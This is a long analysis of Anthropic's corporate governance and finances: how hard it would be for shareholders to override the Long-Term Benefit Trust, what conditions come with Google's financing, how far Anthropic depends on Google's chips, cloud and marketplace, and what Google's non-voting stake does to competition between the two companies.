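From the beginning, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues explained that Anthropic allowed this because the Trust was an experiment. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power over more of the board.

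Some provision for amending the trust is hard to avoid. The trustees elect one another, so voters could not remove them if they proved incompetent or feuded constantly, and a lawsuit would help only if they had broken their duties. Many company documents look unwise ten years later, and a trust that nobody could amend would be a poor choice to oversee a company developing a technology this new.

The provision could also make the Trust pointless. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks how AI companies handle safety, made this argument in 2024 in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the majority required. If 60% of the shares were enough, the trustees would have power only until they used it in a way that investors disliked. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own a large part of the shares needed.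 In AI Lab Watch's view, Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could "actually do anything that stockholders don't like".

The supermajority requirement protects the Trust less than the word suggests. Requiring two thirds of a parliament to amend a constitution works because the parties disagree, and shareholders disagree much less. If the trustees' directors shut down Anthropic's best-selling model for a year, nearly every investor would lose money, and a supermajority that had seemed impossible might form within a week. A high threshold protects the Trust properly only if some large shareholders care about something besides the share price.

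Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time magazine in 2024 that Google and Amazon owned no voting shares, and that their shares would therefore not count towards a supermajority to rewrite the Trust's rules.

More documents became public in 2026. loops read the charter that Anthropic adopted in September and found nothing that let shareholders override the Trust. The charter allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share, which would end its special powers, but only with the consent of the Trust and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. Any provision for overriding the Trust without the trustees' consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. loops urged Anthropic to publish it.

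Rijo reported that Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus on 26 October, as Exhibit 99.1, alongside the founders' agreement. The filing largely ended the complaint about secrecy, three years after the Trust began. Bilanz had called the Trust opaque four days earlier, which was fair at the time.

The Financial Times has reported that the required majority is 85%. Based on that report, the charter and Israel's explanation, there have been two ways to end the Trust. The trustees and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders could agree to end it, or holders of 85% of the voting shares could end it over the trustees' objections. Google's and Amazon's non-voting shares would be excluded from that 85% count.

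Both descriptions predate the offering, at which Anthropic replaced its charter and share classes. Google's and Amazon's shares are still non-voting, so excluding them from the 85% would be consistent with the rest of the structure. But "85% of shareholders" could be counted in more than one way, and the effect of choosing one over another is worth checking.

### If Google and Amazon both wanted the Trust gone

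Suppose Google and Amazon agree that the Trust is costing them money and try to end it. The trustees refuse to leave, so the two companies need the 85% vote. Here is how they would stand under three possible counting rules, using the share counts from the offering. The seven founders together hold about 1.68 billion Class A shares.

| What counts towards the 85% | Google's and Amazon's part | The founders' part | Could it pass without the founders? |
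|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | None | About 20% | No |
| All general votes, including the Class F share | None | About 60% | No |
| All shares with a claim on profits | About 28% | About 13% | Only if nearly every other shareholder agreed |

Under the first two rules, Google and Amazon cannot help approve the change, and the founders can block it because they hold more than 15%.

The third rule is the most favourable to Google and Amazon. They would begin with 3.71 billion of roughly 13.35 billion shares, and would need 11.35 billion. If the founders refused, the part of the remaining shares that they would have to win over is

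(11.35 − 3.71) ÷ (13.35 − 3.71 − 1.68) ≈ 96%

This is not achievable in practice. Many small shareholders never vote, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund has about a tenth of those remaining shares. If the fund didn't support the proposal, it would fail even if every other shareholder except the founders did. Amazon could convert the rest of its notes into shares first, but the two companies would still need about 93% of the remaining shares.

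If the threshold were lower, with all shares counted and two thirds enough to override the Trust, Google and Amazon would need the support of only about 65% of the shares that neither they nor the founders own. A year of bad results could win them that support. AI Lab Watch was therefore right to insist on the number, because the threshold determines whether the Trust is close to powerless or fairly secure.

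Selling their shares would not help Google and Amazon much either. The sold shares would become Class A, which would cut the founders' portion of that class from 20% to about 14%, just too little to block an 85% vote alone. But the vote would need 98% of the other Class A holders to pass without the founders, and Google and Amazon would have given up their investment.

Amending Anthropic's charter would be no easier, since the board would have to propose the change and the Trust elects most of the board.

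If Google and Amazon did eliminate the Class T share and nothing replaced it, the general vote would presumably elect all seven directors. Dario Amodei and his co-founders control that vote, so they, rather than the two investors, would choose the whole board.

Shareholders' best chance would be to persuade the founders, who have something to gain. A founder who has quarrelled with the trustees might welcome an excuse to remove them. If the founders agreed, the proposal would need about 81% of the other Class A shares under the first rule, or roughly 63% under the second. Both figures would be difficult to reach, but angry investors could perhaps reach the lower one.

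The founders are therefore the Trust's main protection against investors, but they are also the people best placed to end it with investors' help. Google has no shareholder right that could force the founders to keep or end the Trust. To influence them, it would have to persuade them or use whatever bargaining power it has as a source of money and chips.

### Empty seats and second-hand information

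Shareholders don't need to end the Trust if the trustees don't use their powers, and the trustees have sometimes been slow to use them. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. The next new trustee, Fontaine, joined more than a year after Christiano left. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) but was no longer on the list of trustees by October. Stubbs joined that month, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), and a seat was still empty.

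Kreps's seat on the board was still empty five months after he left, and loops thought that the trustees "should really get on filling that vacant seat". The tie-breaking rule gives this complaint some force. Directors chosen by the trustees could have been a majority while Anthropic was settling the terms on which it would go public, but they were only three of the six.

Good candidates for director and trustee are scarce. A director of Anthropic must understand large companies, have time for the work, and be free of conflicts with a firm that sells to much of the economy. A trustee must also give up any chance of owning shares in one of the most valuable companies in the world. It is probably better to choose carefully than quickly, but Anthropic's valuation nearly tripled between February and November 2026, and a body that takes a year to replace its members may be too late to influence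 the decisions it cared about.

The trustees also depend on Anthropic for most of what they know. They have no laboratory, so if a test shows that Claude can do something alarming, Anthropic's staff learn of it first and write the account that others read. Staff could mislead the trustees without lying, for example by describing a worrying result in mild terms deep in a long report.

The trustees have some ways to get information themselves. The Trust holds the Class T share, which gives it the same right to inspect records that Google has. Directors have wider access than shareholders, and the trustees can elect directors who will ask awkward questions. Two of the Trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. But all of this depends on somebody suspecting that there is something to find, and a trustee who has heard only good news has little reason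 to demand the minutes.

Kahn expected the public offering to put more pressure on this unusual structure. Anthropic's directors now face quarterly results and a share price that moves every day. If they begin to give in to that pressure, the trustees may see only a series of decisions that each sound reasonable, and replacing a director over any one of them would look like an overreaction.

### After the founders

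If enough founders left for their share to lapse, Class A shareholders alone would fill the three general seats. The Trust would keep its four seats, so it would have by far the most power on the board.

At that point, the board would also divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL. Shareholders would elect only one group a year. With seven directors, the groups would presumably have two, two and three members.

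Companies adopted staggered terms like these to slow down hostile takeovers. If shareholders elect the whole board at once, a bidder can replace every director by winning one vote. With staggered terms, the bidder would normally have to win at least two annual elections to get four seats out of seven. At Anthropic, a bidder could never win more than the three general seats while the Trust survives, so the staggering matters most if the Trust is gone.

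Anthropic has also planned for what would happen without the Class T share, and the filing gives "long-term flexibility if circumstances change" as the reason. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired that share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. This is a rather weak safeguard, because Delaware law gives directors so much discretion over that purpose that a new majority could keep it in the charter and still run the company very differently.

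The check on the designated seat would probably weaken without the founders. The Trust's four directors could then choose the members of the nominating committee, who would have little reason to send the trustees' candidates to an employee vote.

The shareholder override would become more dangerous to the Trust. The founders have pledged to give away about 1.34 billion shares, just under 16% of the Class A shares outstanding after the offering. If charities kept all of these and voted together, they would have just enough votes to block an 85% vote. But charities usually sell donated shares to pay for their work. Once they had sold about 60 million, less than a twentieth of the donated shares, their stake would fall below 15%, and the Trust's survival would depend on other shareholders being willing to lose money to keep it.

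## What conditions come with Google's financing?

Google has no vote with which to threaten Anthropic's directors, but it has promised Anthropic up to $10 billion more if Anthropic asks for it. Google may postpone payment if Anthropic's revenue falls short of certain targets. Delaying or restricting a model lowers revenue, so these targets could make Anthropic less cautious. Anthropic has since raised so much money elsewhere that the effect should now be very small, though it was probably larger for about five weeks in the spring of 2026.

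### What Anthropic can ask for

Google and Anthropic signed the agreement in March 2026. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Access to the additional money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and on conditions in some of its computing capacity agreements with other companies. Anthropic says it has exceeded the revenue targets in the past.

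If Anthropic misses a target, Google can defer payment or choose to pay anyway, but the money isn't cancelled. This choice gives Google more influence than an automatic cutoff would, because being on good terms with Google could help Anthropic get paid on time. Anthropic therefore has a reason to please Google whenever a miss looks likely.

The computing condition is harder to interpret. Anthropic has agreed to rent capacity on Google's AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), from Google and other providers. If the condition refers to those agreements, Google's financing partly rewards Anthropic for using more Google chips.

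Google provides the later money by buying notes that convert into non-voting shares until its stake reaches 14.99%. Unless Google waives this limit, the rest remains an interest-free loan. If Anthropic drew $10 billion and the notes converted at $30 a share, about $8 billion would become shares before Google reached the limit, and the other $2 billion would stay a loan. At the $83 offer price, all $10 billion would convert.

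The conversion price determines how large a stake in Anthropic Google gets for its money. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out several conversion prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding in the contracts it filed.

### From $30 billion to $10 billion

The conditional part of Google's financing has fallen over time. It was $30 billion when news outlets reported on it in April and $20 billion when Anthropic made its filings before the offering, and it is now $10 billion.

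The first $10 billion probably went into the May funding round. Rijo says Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so the contracts support $30 billion as a starting figure. Alphabet's filings record a $20.0 billion commitment to "a private company", which the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) matches to Anthropic in *Adding it Up*. Anthropic had drawn none of that $20 billion by 30 June.

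Google's share purchase in November accounts for the second drop. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the final prospectus describes the purchase as Google's full exercise of an option in the March agreement. Anthropic did not have to meet a revenue target to receive the $10 billion.

Google could have declined the option and kept the whole $20 billion conditional. Buying the shares suggests it cared more about owning them than about keeping a hold over Anthropic's funding, though it may simply have wanted to limit the dilution of its stake.

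### How a revenue target could affect safety

Take the earlier example of a board that holds back a model for three months because it could help criminals attack hospitals, at a cost of $5 billion in revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 was about $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion, based on figures in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). To keep things simple, suppose it then stays at $17.0 billion a quarter. Without the delay, revenue for the twelve months to March 2027 would be, in billions of dollars,

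11.6 + 17.0 + 17.0 + 17.0 = 62.6

If the delay fell in the first quarter of 2027, the total would be $57.6 billion. The delay would make Anthropic miss a hypothetical target of $60 billion, and Google could postpone its payment.

By June, a $17.0 billion quarter would have replaced the $11.6 billion quarter in the twelve-month total. The total would then be $63.0 billion even with the delay, so Anthropic would meet the target three months late.

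Waiting three months for $10 billion would cost Anthropic about $225 million in interest if it borrowed that amount in the meantime at 9% a year, the rate on its notes from the chipmaker Broadcom. That is less than 5% of the $5 billion the delay had already cost, so a board prepared to give up $5 billion to protect hospitals would be very unlikely to change its mind over the interest.

The condition would matter more if Anthropic needed Google's money to pay its bills and couldn't borrow elsewhere. It would also matter more if the targets rose every quarter, because Anthropic might then spend years catching up after one delay.

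Permanent restrictions could cost Anthropic more revenue than a delayed launch. A delay stops affecting the twelve-month revenue total after a year, but turning away customers who violate the usage policy would reduce every later total as well. Anthropic estimates that such customers brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

Anthropic might recover some of that lost revenue from other customers, who could use the chips freed by delaying a model or banning a customer. Anthropic buys expensive short-term computing when demand is high, and it spent $5.0 billion on it in the third quarter.

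### How much the money matters

The pressure on Anthropic depends on how much it needs the money. This table compares Google's conditional financing with Anthropic's latest fundraising and its computing costs at three points in 2026.

| | Late April | End of June | After the November offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional money left from Google | $30 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Anthropic's latest fundraising | $30 billion (February) | $65 billion (May) | $117 billion (after fees) |
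| Google's money as a percentage of that | 100% | 31% | 9% |
| Anthropic's quarterly computing bill | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion | about $17.7 billion |
| How long Google's money would cover the bill | 16 months | 6 months | 7 weeks |

The first two computing bills are Anthropic's spending in the second and third quarters. The last is one-fourth of the $70.7 billion in commitments that Zinner says fall due in the twelve months after 30 September. Nearly all of Anthropic's commitments are for computing and infrastructure.

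In late April, the conditional money was as large as Anthropic's February funding round. If Google's targets influenced any decision about releasing a model, they most likely did so then. But Anthropic did not need the money to survive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its second-quarter profit at $974 million, so Google's money would mostly have helped it expand.

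Within five weeks, the May round had raised about $50 billion beyond what the large cloud companies had already promised, far more than Google was holding back. Anthropic had still not drawn the remaining $20 billion at the end of June. It may not have met the computing condition, but a company desperate for cash would probably have tried harder to get the money.

The offering reduced the pressure much further. Anthropic could pay the full $70.7 billion from the proceeds and have about $46 billion left, before counting customer revenue. Losing all of Google's $10 billion would not force Anthropic to cancel anything that year.

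Anthropic's commitments over the following years total roughly $900 billion, so it may well need to raise money again. Analysts disagree about how easy that will be. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the bottleneck for AI companies in the near term. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, describes growing fear among lenders funding the AI boom.

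The remaining $10 billion is too small to matter much. Anthropic can replace it if lenders stay willing to lend. If they don't, it would cover only about 1% of the commitments, and Anthropic's revenue might already be falling short of the targets. A new and much larger agreement with Google, negotiated after other investors had lost interest, would be more worrying.

### What other suppliers ask for

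Google is one of several companies that sell Anthropic computing power and also finance it. Here are its terms beside those of three others.

| Supplier | Money still available | What Anthropic needs to receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $10 billion | Revenue targets and conditions in other companies' computing agreements |
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Milestones for computing capacity |
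| AMD | Up to $2.5 billion | Milestones for delivering and deploying AMD's chips, plus pricing and financing terms |
| Broadcom | A $42 billion commitment, as of the October filing | Rent due on equipment leased from Broadcom |

Suppliers, then, normally attach conditions to their money. Google is unusual among these four because its disclosed conditions include Anthropic's revenue, so they are the most directly exposed to a safety decision. If Anthropic held back a model for three months, Amazon could still build data centres and AMD could still deliver chips, so their milestones would not have to slip.

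The other suppliers' conditions can still put pressure on Anthropic, but more slowly. Each chip or capacity milestone brings Anthropic more computing power, which it must then pay for by selling its models.

Broadcom's terms are harsher in other ways. Its notes cover only rent and provide no cash. They carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". Rijo explains that the interest is added to the debt.

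Amazon has a different kind of protection on $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans. When the loans come due, Amazon can choose to collect by reducing what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements, according to Zinner. That could let Amazon recover at least part of its money even if Anthropic were short of cash.

### Terms that would give Google a say

Lenders often protect themselves with covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will run its business. A company might promise not to take on more debt or sell a major division without the lender's consent.

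No covenant of this kind has come to light in Google's agreement, nor has any right to approve Anthropic's decisions, any promise to use Google exclusively, or any default term that would give Google control. The agreement could still contain such terms, because press accounts of a long contract concentrate on the money and can leave out standard clauses.

Anthropic's behaviour supports the same conclusion, at least on exclusivity. Its hardware includes Nvidia and AMD chips and Amazon's Trainium as well as Google's TPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). It also accepted a large investment from Amazon in April and sold shares to Nvidia and AMD in November. If Google had a broad right to block deals with its competitors, it does not appear to have used it to stop these.

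The blacked-out passages probably don't give Google a veto over model releases. US securities rules let a company withhold details from a filed contract only if it treats them as private or confidential and they are not material, which roughly means they would not matter to a reasonable investor. A competitor's power to block Anthropic's releases would matter to almost anyone buying its shares.

By the same rule, Anthropic must have judged the revenue targets immaterial. This fits the small sums above, but outsiders cannot check that judgment because they don't know how high the targets are or how quickly they rise. A company that already earns $17 billion a quarter would easily meet a target of $40 billion a year, but one badly timed delay could be expensive if the target were $150 billion.

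Later changes to the agreement may also be hard to track. American companies must describe their dealings with large shareholders, but the rule measures a shareholder's size by voting shares. As Cape Fear Advisors pointed out, the section of Anthropic's prospectus on such dealings therefore does not cover Google or Amazon. Anthropic would still have to disclose a material new agreement with Google, but Anthropic itself would make the first judgment about whether the agreement was material.

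## How far does Anthropic depend on Google's chips, cloud and customers?

Anthropic could probably replace the last $10 billion of Google's financing within weeks, but replacing Google's chips would take years. Google's cloud contract makes up about 13% of the computing Anthropic has agreed to pay for, and Google-designed chips may make up nearly half. This dependence gives Google some power to demand better terms, but using that power would put a large customer and the value of Google's own shares at risk.

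### What Google supplies

Anthropic owns very little of the hardware that Claude runs on. Other companies buy the chips and put up the buildings, and Anthropic pays to use them. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

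Google's contribution is mainly TPUs, which it also uses for its own models. A deal in October 2025 covered up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and companies measure data centres this way because the electricity supply limits how many chips can run. On 6 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of newer TPUs, starting in 2027. Later that month, alongside its $40 billion investment, Google agreed to supply five gigawatts over five years. The two April announcements probably overlap, since Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives a combined figure of five gigawatts for Google and Broadcom.

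Broadcom helps Google turn its TPU designs into chips that a factory can make. It also has equipment leases directly with Anthropic worth about $161.2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lost $42bn in 2025 as revenue grew 12-fold, Reuters reports* (2026).

Here are Anthropic's largest computing contracts. Most of the figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and Zinner.

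| Supplier | Main chips | What Anthropic expects to pay | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Google TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | 2026 to 2033 |
| Google and other providers | Google TPUs | $125 billion to $150 billion | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 |
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Leases of about five years |
| Amazon | Amazon Trainium | At least $110.0 billion | 2026 to 2036 |
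| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | 2026 to 2033 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |

Anthropic's commitments total $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Google Cloud's minimum is about 13% of that. Google-designed chips account for a much larger share. The three TPU rows add up to between $407 billion and $433 billion, or 40% to 48% of all Anthropic's commitments. The range is wide partly because the $900.9 billion may not include the deliveries from 2028 onwards. The estimate also assumes that Broadcom's leases are all for TPUs.

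Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. About $213.8 billion, a little under a quarter of the total in the 2 November filing, depends on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, or comes from contracts that a party can terminate (Cape Fear Advisors). Google's contract is much harder to leave, because Anthropic can end it only if Google seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. Anthropic told prospective investors that if it spends less than the minimum, "we must pay Google the difference".

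Anthropic's contract with Google makes caution more expensive, because Anthropic would still owe the minimum payment if it held back a model and left chips idle. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no such promise and can leave at any time. The contract has this effect even if Google asks for nothing, and Amazon's contract works the same way.

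Anthropic will depend on Google more in a few years than it does now. By Sean's arithmetic, the Google contract's minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year, which would be 23% of the $70.7 billion Anthropic owes its suppliers in the year after September 2026. Anthropic will probably pay Google less than that in that year because much of Google's capacity has yet to arrive. SpaceX is a bigger supplier in the short run. Once it delivers all its capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, it will cost about $3.1 billion a month, more than twice Google's average.

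### The hold-up problem

When a company makes investments that are useful only with a particular partner, that partner may later be able to demand better terms, which economists call "hold-up". Suppose two suppliers each offer chips for $100 million a year, and a company would have to spend $30 million adapting its software to either. Before the company chooses, neither supplier can charge much more than the other. Once it has adapted to the first supplier's chips, switching would cost $130 million in the first year, so the first supplier can raise its price for that year to just under $130 million without losing the customer.

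The standard example of hold-up, in which a supplier exploits a customer's dependence, is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors in the 1920s. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that Fisher exploited GM, partly by refusing to build its plants near GM's, until GM bought the company in 1926. Ronald Coase later reviewed the history and concluded that the hold-up never happened. He thought companies usually avoid this behaviour because they want to keep doing business. His view is a good reason not to assume that Google will exploit every advantage it has.

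In a hypothetical hold-up, Anthropic plans to train a model on TPUs due in June 2027. Its engineers spend the winter tuning their code for TPUs, since code that runs fast on one kind of chip often runs slowly on another. Its sales staff promise customers the extra capacity. In May, Google announces a four-month delay and hints that Anthropic would get its chips sooner if it signed a longer contract. Anthropic can wait, sign the contract, or rewrite its code for other chips, which it would still have to find.

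Anthropic might never learn whether the delay was genuine. Data centres often open late, and Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule. Google also has an ordinary business reason to put Anthropic second, because Gemini needs the same chips. Anthropic warned prospective investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

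Google would more likely ask for money or a longer contract than for a say in when Anthropic releases its models. A demand about releases would be hard to keep secret and would attract regulators' attention. Anthropic's managers might still become more careful around Google without being asked, for example by toning down published research that made Gemini look unsafe. Nothing published suggests they have, but outsiders would struggle to detect it.

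### What restrains Google

Google is bound by its contract too. But Anthropic's main disclosed remedy is to end the agreement after a serious breach, which is of little use when Anthropic is short of chips. A lawsuit over late delivery would probably last longer than the delay. Microsoft's contract offers a more practical remedy, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver and spend the money elsewhere. Published accounts of Google's contract describe no similar right.

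Google's financial interests are a stronger restraint. It earns the money only as it delivers working capacity, so a delay would postpone revenue from one of its biggest customers. A delay would probably also lower the value of its Anthropic shares. A 10% fall from the offer price would cost Google about $15 billion on paper, nearly as much as Anthropic's average payment for a year. Other companies considering renting TPUs would also notice if Google put pressure on Anthropic, and might choose Nvidia instead.

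Anthropic has spent years making itself less vulnerable to pressure from any one supplier. It built software that assigns jobs to Google's, Amazon's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. In its filing, it describes managing them "as a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). If Google's chips became unavailable, Anthropic could send many customers' requests to Amazon's.

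Anthropic can move some kinds of work between chips more easily than others. Each customer's request to Claude is a small job that can run on any chip with a suitable version of the model. Training a large model usually requires thousands of similar, closely connected chips working together for weeks, and Anthropic could not easily replace half of them with another company's chips partway through. A hold-up in chip supply would therefore do more damage to the next model than to the models already on sale.

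Anthropic is also trying to rely less on the cloud companies through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips and has partners run dedicated data centres. Google would find it much harder to reassign TPUs to Gemini if they were in data centres it did not run. But Anthropic would still depend on Google to supply the next generation of TPUs, and probably some of the software that makes them work.

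Anthropic's alternatives to Google also have weaknesses. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through its Grok models, and either side can end their agreements on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in January and March 2027. If SpaceX withdrew in spring 2027, much of the replacement capacity might arrive too late, because nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments falls due after September 2027. Anthropic would then have to rely more heavily on Google and Amazon, and either could demand tougher terms.

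### What losing Google's capacity would cost

Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter. It said this "costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its long-term contracts, but did not say how much more.

In the second quarter, Anthropic earned about $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing. At that rate, its third-quarter revenue would have required about $8.2 billion of computing, but it spent $9.9 billion. If the higher price of short-term computing explains the whole $1.7 billion difference, then the $5.0 billion bought what would normally have cost $3.3 billion:

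5.0 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 1.5

Short-term computing would then cost about 50% more. The true premium could be higher, because Anthropic's efficiency gains during the quarter hid part of the extra cost. It could be lower if Anthropic put more of its computing into research, which brings in no immediate revenue.

Replacing $16.5 billion a year of Google's capacity at that premium would cost nearly $25 billion, or about $8 billion extra. The extra cost is roughly 12% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic could afford it for several years, because it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and its November share sales added more than $100 billion.

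Finding replacement chips would be harder. If Anthropic found none and cut all its work in proportion, it would lose about $28 billion of revenue a year, based on the third quarter's $1.72 of revenue per dollar spent on computing. Not paying Google would save it $16.5 billion, leaving it about $12 billion a year worse off.

If Anthropic had less computing power, it would probably cut research before it cut service to customers. It uses most of its computing for research and development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Revenue might hold steady for a while, but the next models would be delayed. Safety research and testing also need chips, so Anthropic would have to choose between protecting that work and keeping up with its competitors.

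These figures cover only Google Cloud. If Google stopped all TPU supply, including the equipment from Broadcom, the loss could be about three times as large. Broadcom's leases alone are worth about $32 billion a year when spread over five years. Google would presumably have to break several contracts to cut off all TPU supply, so this is unlikely, but the scenario shows how much Anthropic relies on the chip design.

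### Selling Claude through Google

Google also brings Anthropic customers through its cloud marketplace, which bills them for Claude, keeps a fee, and passes the rest to Anthropic. Many companies prefer to buy this way because they have already promised to spend a certain amount with their cloud provider and have approved its security.

Marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. EconoTimes put the share at 48%, or about $7.8 billion, for the first half of 2026. It was about 44% for the first nine months, so it must have fallen in the third quarter.

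Anthropic has not published Google's share of these sales. Amazon's share is probably larger, since Amazon has long been one of Anthropic's main sales partners. If Google accounted for half of these sales, it would have brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The true figure is probably lower, particularly as Microsoft now sells Claude too.

Reuters estimated that Amazon and Google together received about $351 million in fees in 2025 on $2.16 billion of Claude sales, or 16 cents per dollar. At the same rate, Google's fees for the first half of 2026 would be around $600 million if Google made half the sales. That is a small sum for Google, which would rather sell a customer Gemini and keep the whole price. But a company that buys Claude through Google remains a Google Cloud customer and may buy storage and other services there.

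Google could make Claude harder to buy by displaying Gemini more prominently or telling its salespeople to recommend Gemini first. It could also raise the fee when the agreement is renewed. Anthropic would keep some of the affected customers, because it has its own contracts with them and they could buy Claude directly or through Amazon or Microsoft. Others would stay with Google and switch to Gemini, particularly if buying Claude elsewhere meant months of new security checks.

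Amazon and Google also collect payments from customers who buy Anthropic's products through their marketplaces. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and the two companies were collecting 60% of it. A dispute with either company could delay payment to Anthropic even when the customer had paid on time. This risk mattered more when Anthropic had $20 billion in the bank than it does now.

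In its filing, Anthropic presents these partnerships as an advantage because they give it access to sales networks it could not easily build itself. It also acknowledges that partners who both invest in and compete with it have conflicts of interest. Cloud providers can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, so Google can learn a good deal about Anthropic's business without a board seat. Anthropic warns that the providers' knowledge of these terms could affect how much computing they give it and how hard they promote Claude.

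### How much Google needs Anthropic

Losing Anthropic's business would hurt Google too. Anthropic's minimum payments average about $4.1 billion a quarter, or 13% of Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $30.71 billion according to Xinhua. That revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier, and investors would probably be unhappy if the growth stopped.

Anthropic also accounts for a large part of Google Cloud's backlog, the work that customers have ordered but Google has not yet delivered. Alphabet reports only the total, which is in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's minimum commitment would be about 24% of a $500 billion backlog. At Amazon, where both numbers are public, Anthropic's $110 billion is about 19% of the backlog.

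Google's share of the later TPU deliveries could raise its figure further. Zinner mentions an earlier report that Anthropic had promised Google Cloud $200 billion over five years, well above the minimum in the filings. The $200 billion may include some of those later deliveries.

Anthropic has an even larger effect on Alphabet's reported profits. Alphabet made $99.03 billion in the second quarter on its stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Alphabet did not say how much came from each company, but Anthropic's share can be estimated from its funding rounds. Anthropic was valued at about $395 billion after Google and Amazon invested in April, and at $900 billion in the May round, before counting the new money. Google owned between 10% and 14% of Anthropic, depending on how the shares are counted, so its gain was roughly $50 billion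 to $70 billion. By comparison, Alphabet's operating profit in the third quarter was $40.58 billion.

Those gains do not pay for data centres. Alphabet's capital spending reached a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter, and its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was negative $9.1 billion, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Google needs customers to pay for the capacity it is building, and Anthropic has promised to do so until 2033.

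Google would still survive a break more easily than Anthropic would. Alphabet's revenue is running at about $510 billion a year, and Anthropic's average annual payment is about 3% of that. While AI chips are scarce, Google could use Anthropic's TPUs for Gemini or rent them to another customer, but Anthropic would have to look for replacements.

If chips became plentiful, Google would have more to lose if Anthropic left, because it might struggle to fill its new data centres. Anthropic could then find cheaper computing elsewhere, but the minimum payments would limit how much it saved by switching.

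## What can a non-voting stake in a competitor change?

Google's shares give it no power over Anthropic's decisions, but they give it a reason to compete with Anthropic a little less fiercely. When a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Google loses a sale but gets a small part of the money back through its stake. Because the stake is only 13.4%, the effect should be slight. Competition authorities in the UK and the US have examined the relationship using unpublished internal documents. The UK authority decided that Google could not steer Anthropic, but that was before Google committed $40 billion in April 2026.

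### What Google gets back when it loses a customer

Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, worked out how financial interest and control each affect competition when a shareholder is also a competitor. They called a stake that brings profits without control a "silent financial interest", which describes Google's shares well. The owner of a silent stake runs its own business as if it wanted to maximise

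its own profit + s × the competitor's profit

where s is the fraction of the competitor that it owns.

Suppose Gemini and Claude subscriptions each sell for $100 a month and cost $50 to provide. Google raises its price slightly and loses ten subscriptions. Three of those customers switch to Claude, and the other seven go to OpenAI or stop using AI. Anthropic earns an extra $150 of profit. Google's 13.4% of that is about $20, or $2 for each subscription it lost. The stake therefore reduces Google's loss per departing customer from $50 to $48, which makes raising the price slightly more attractive.

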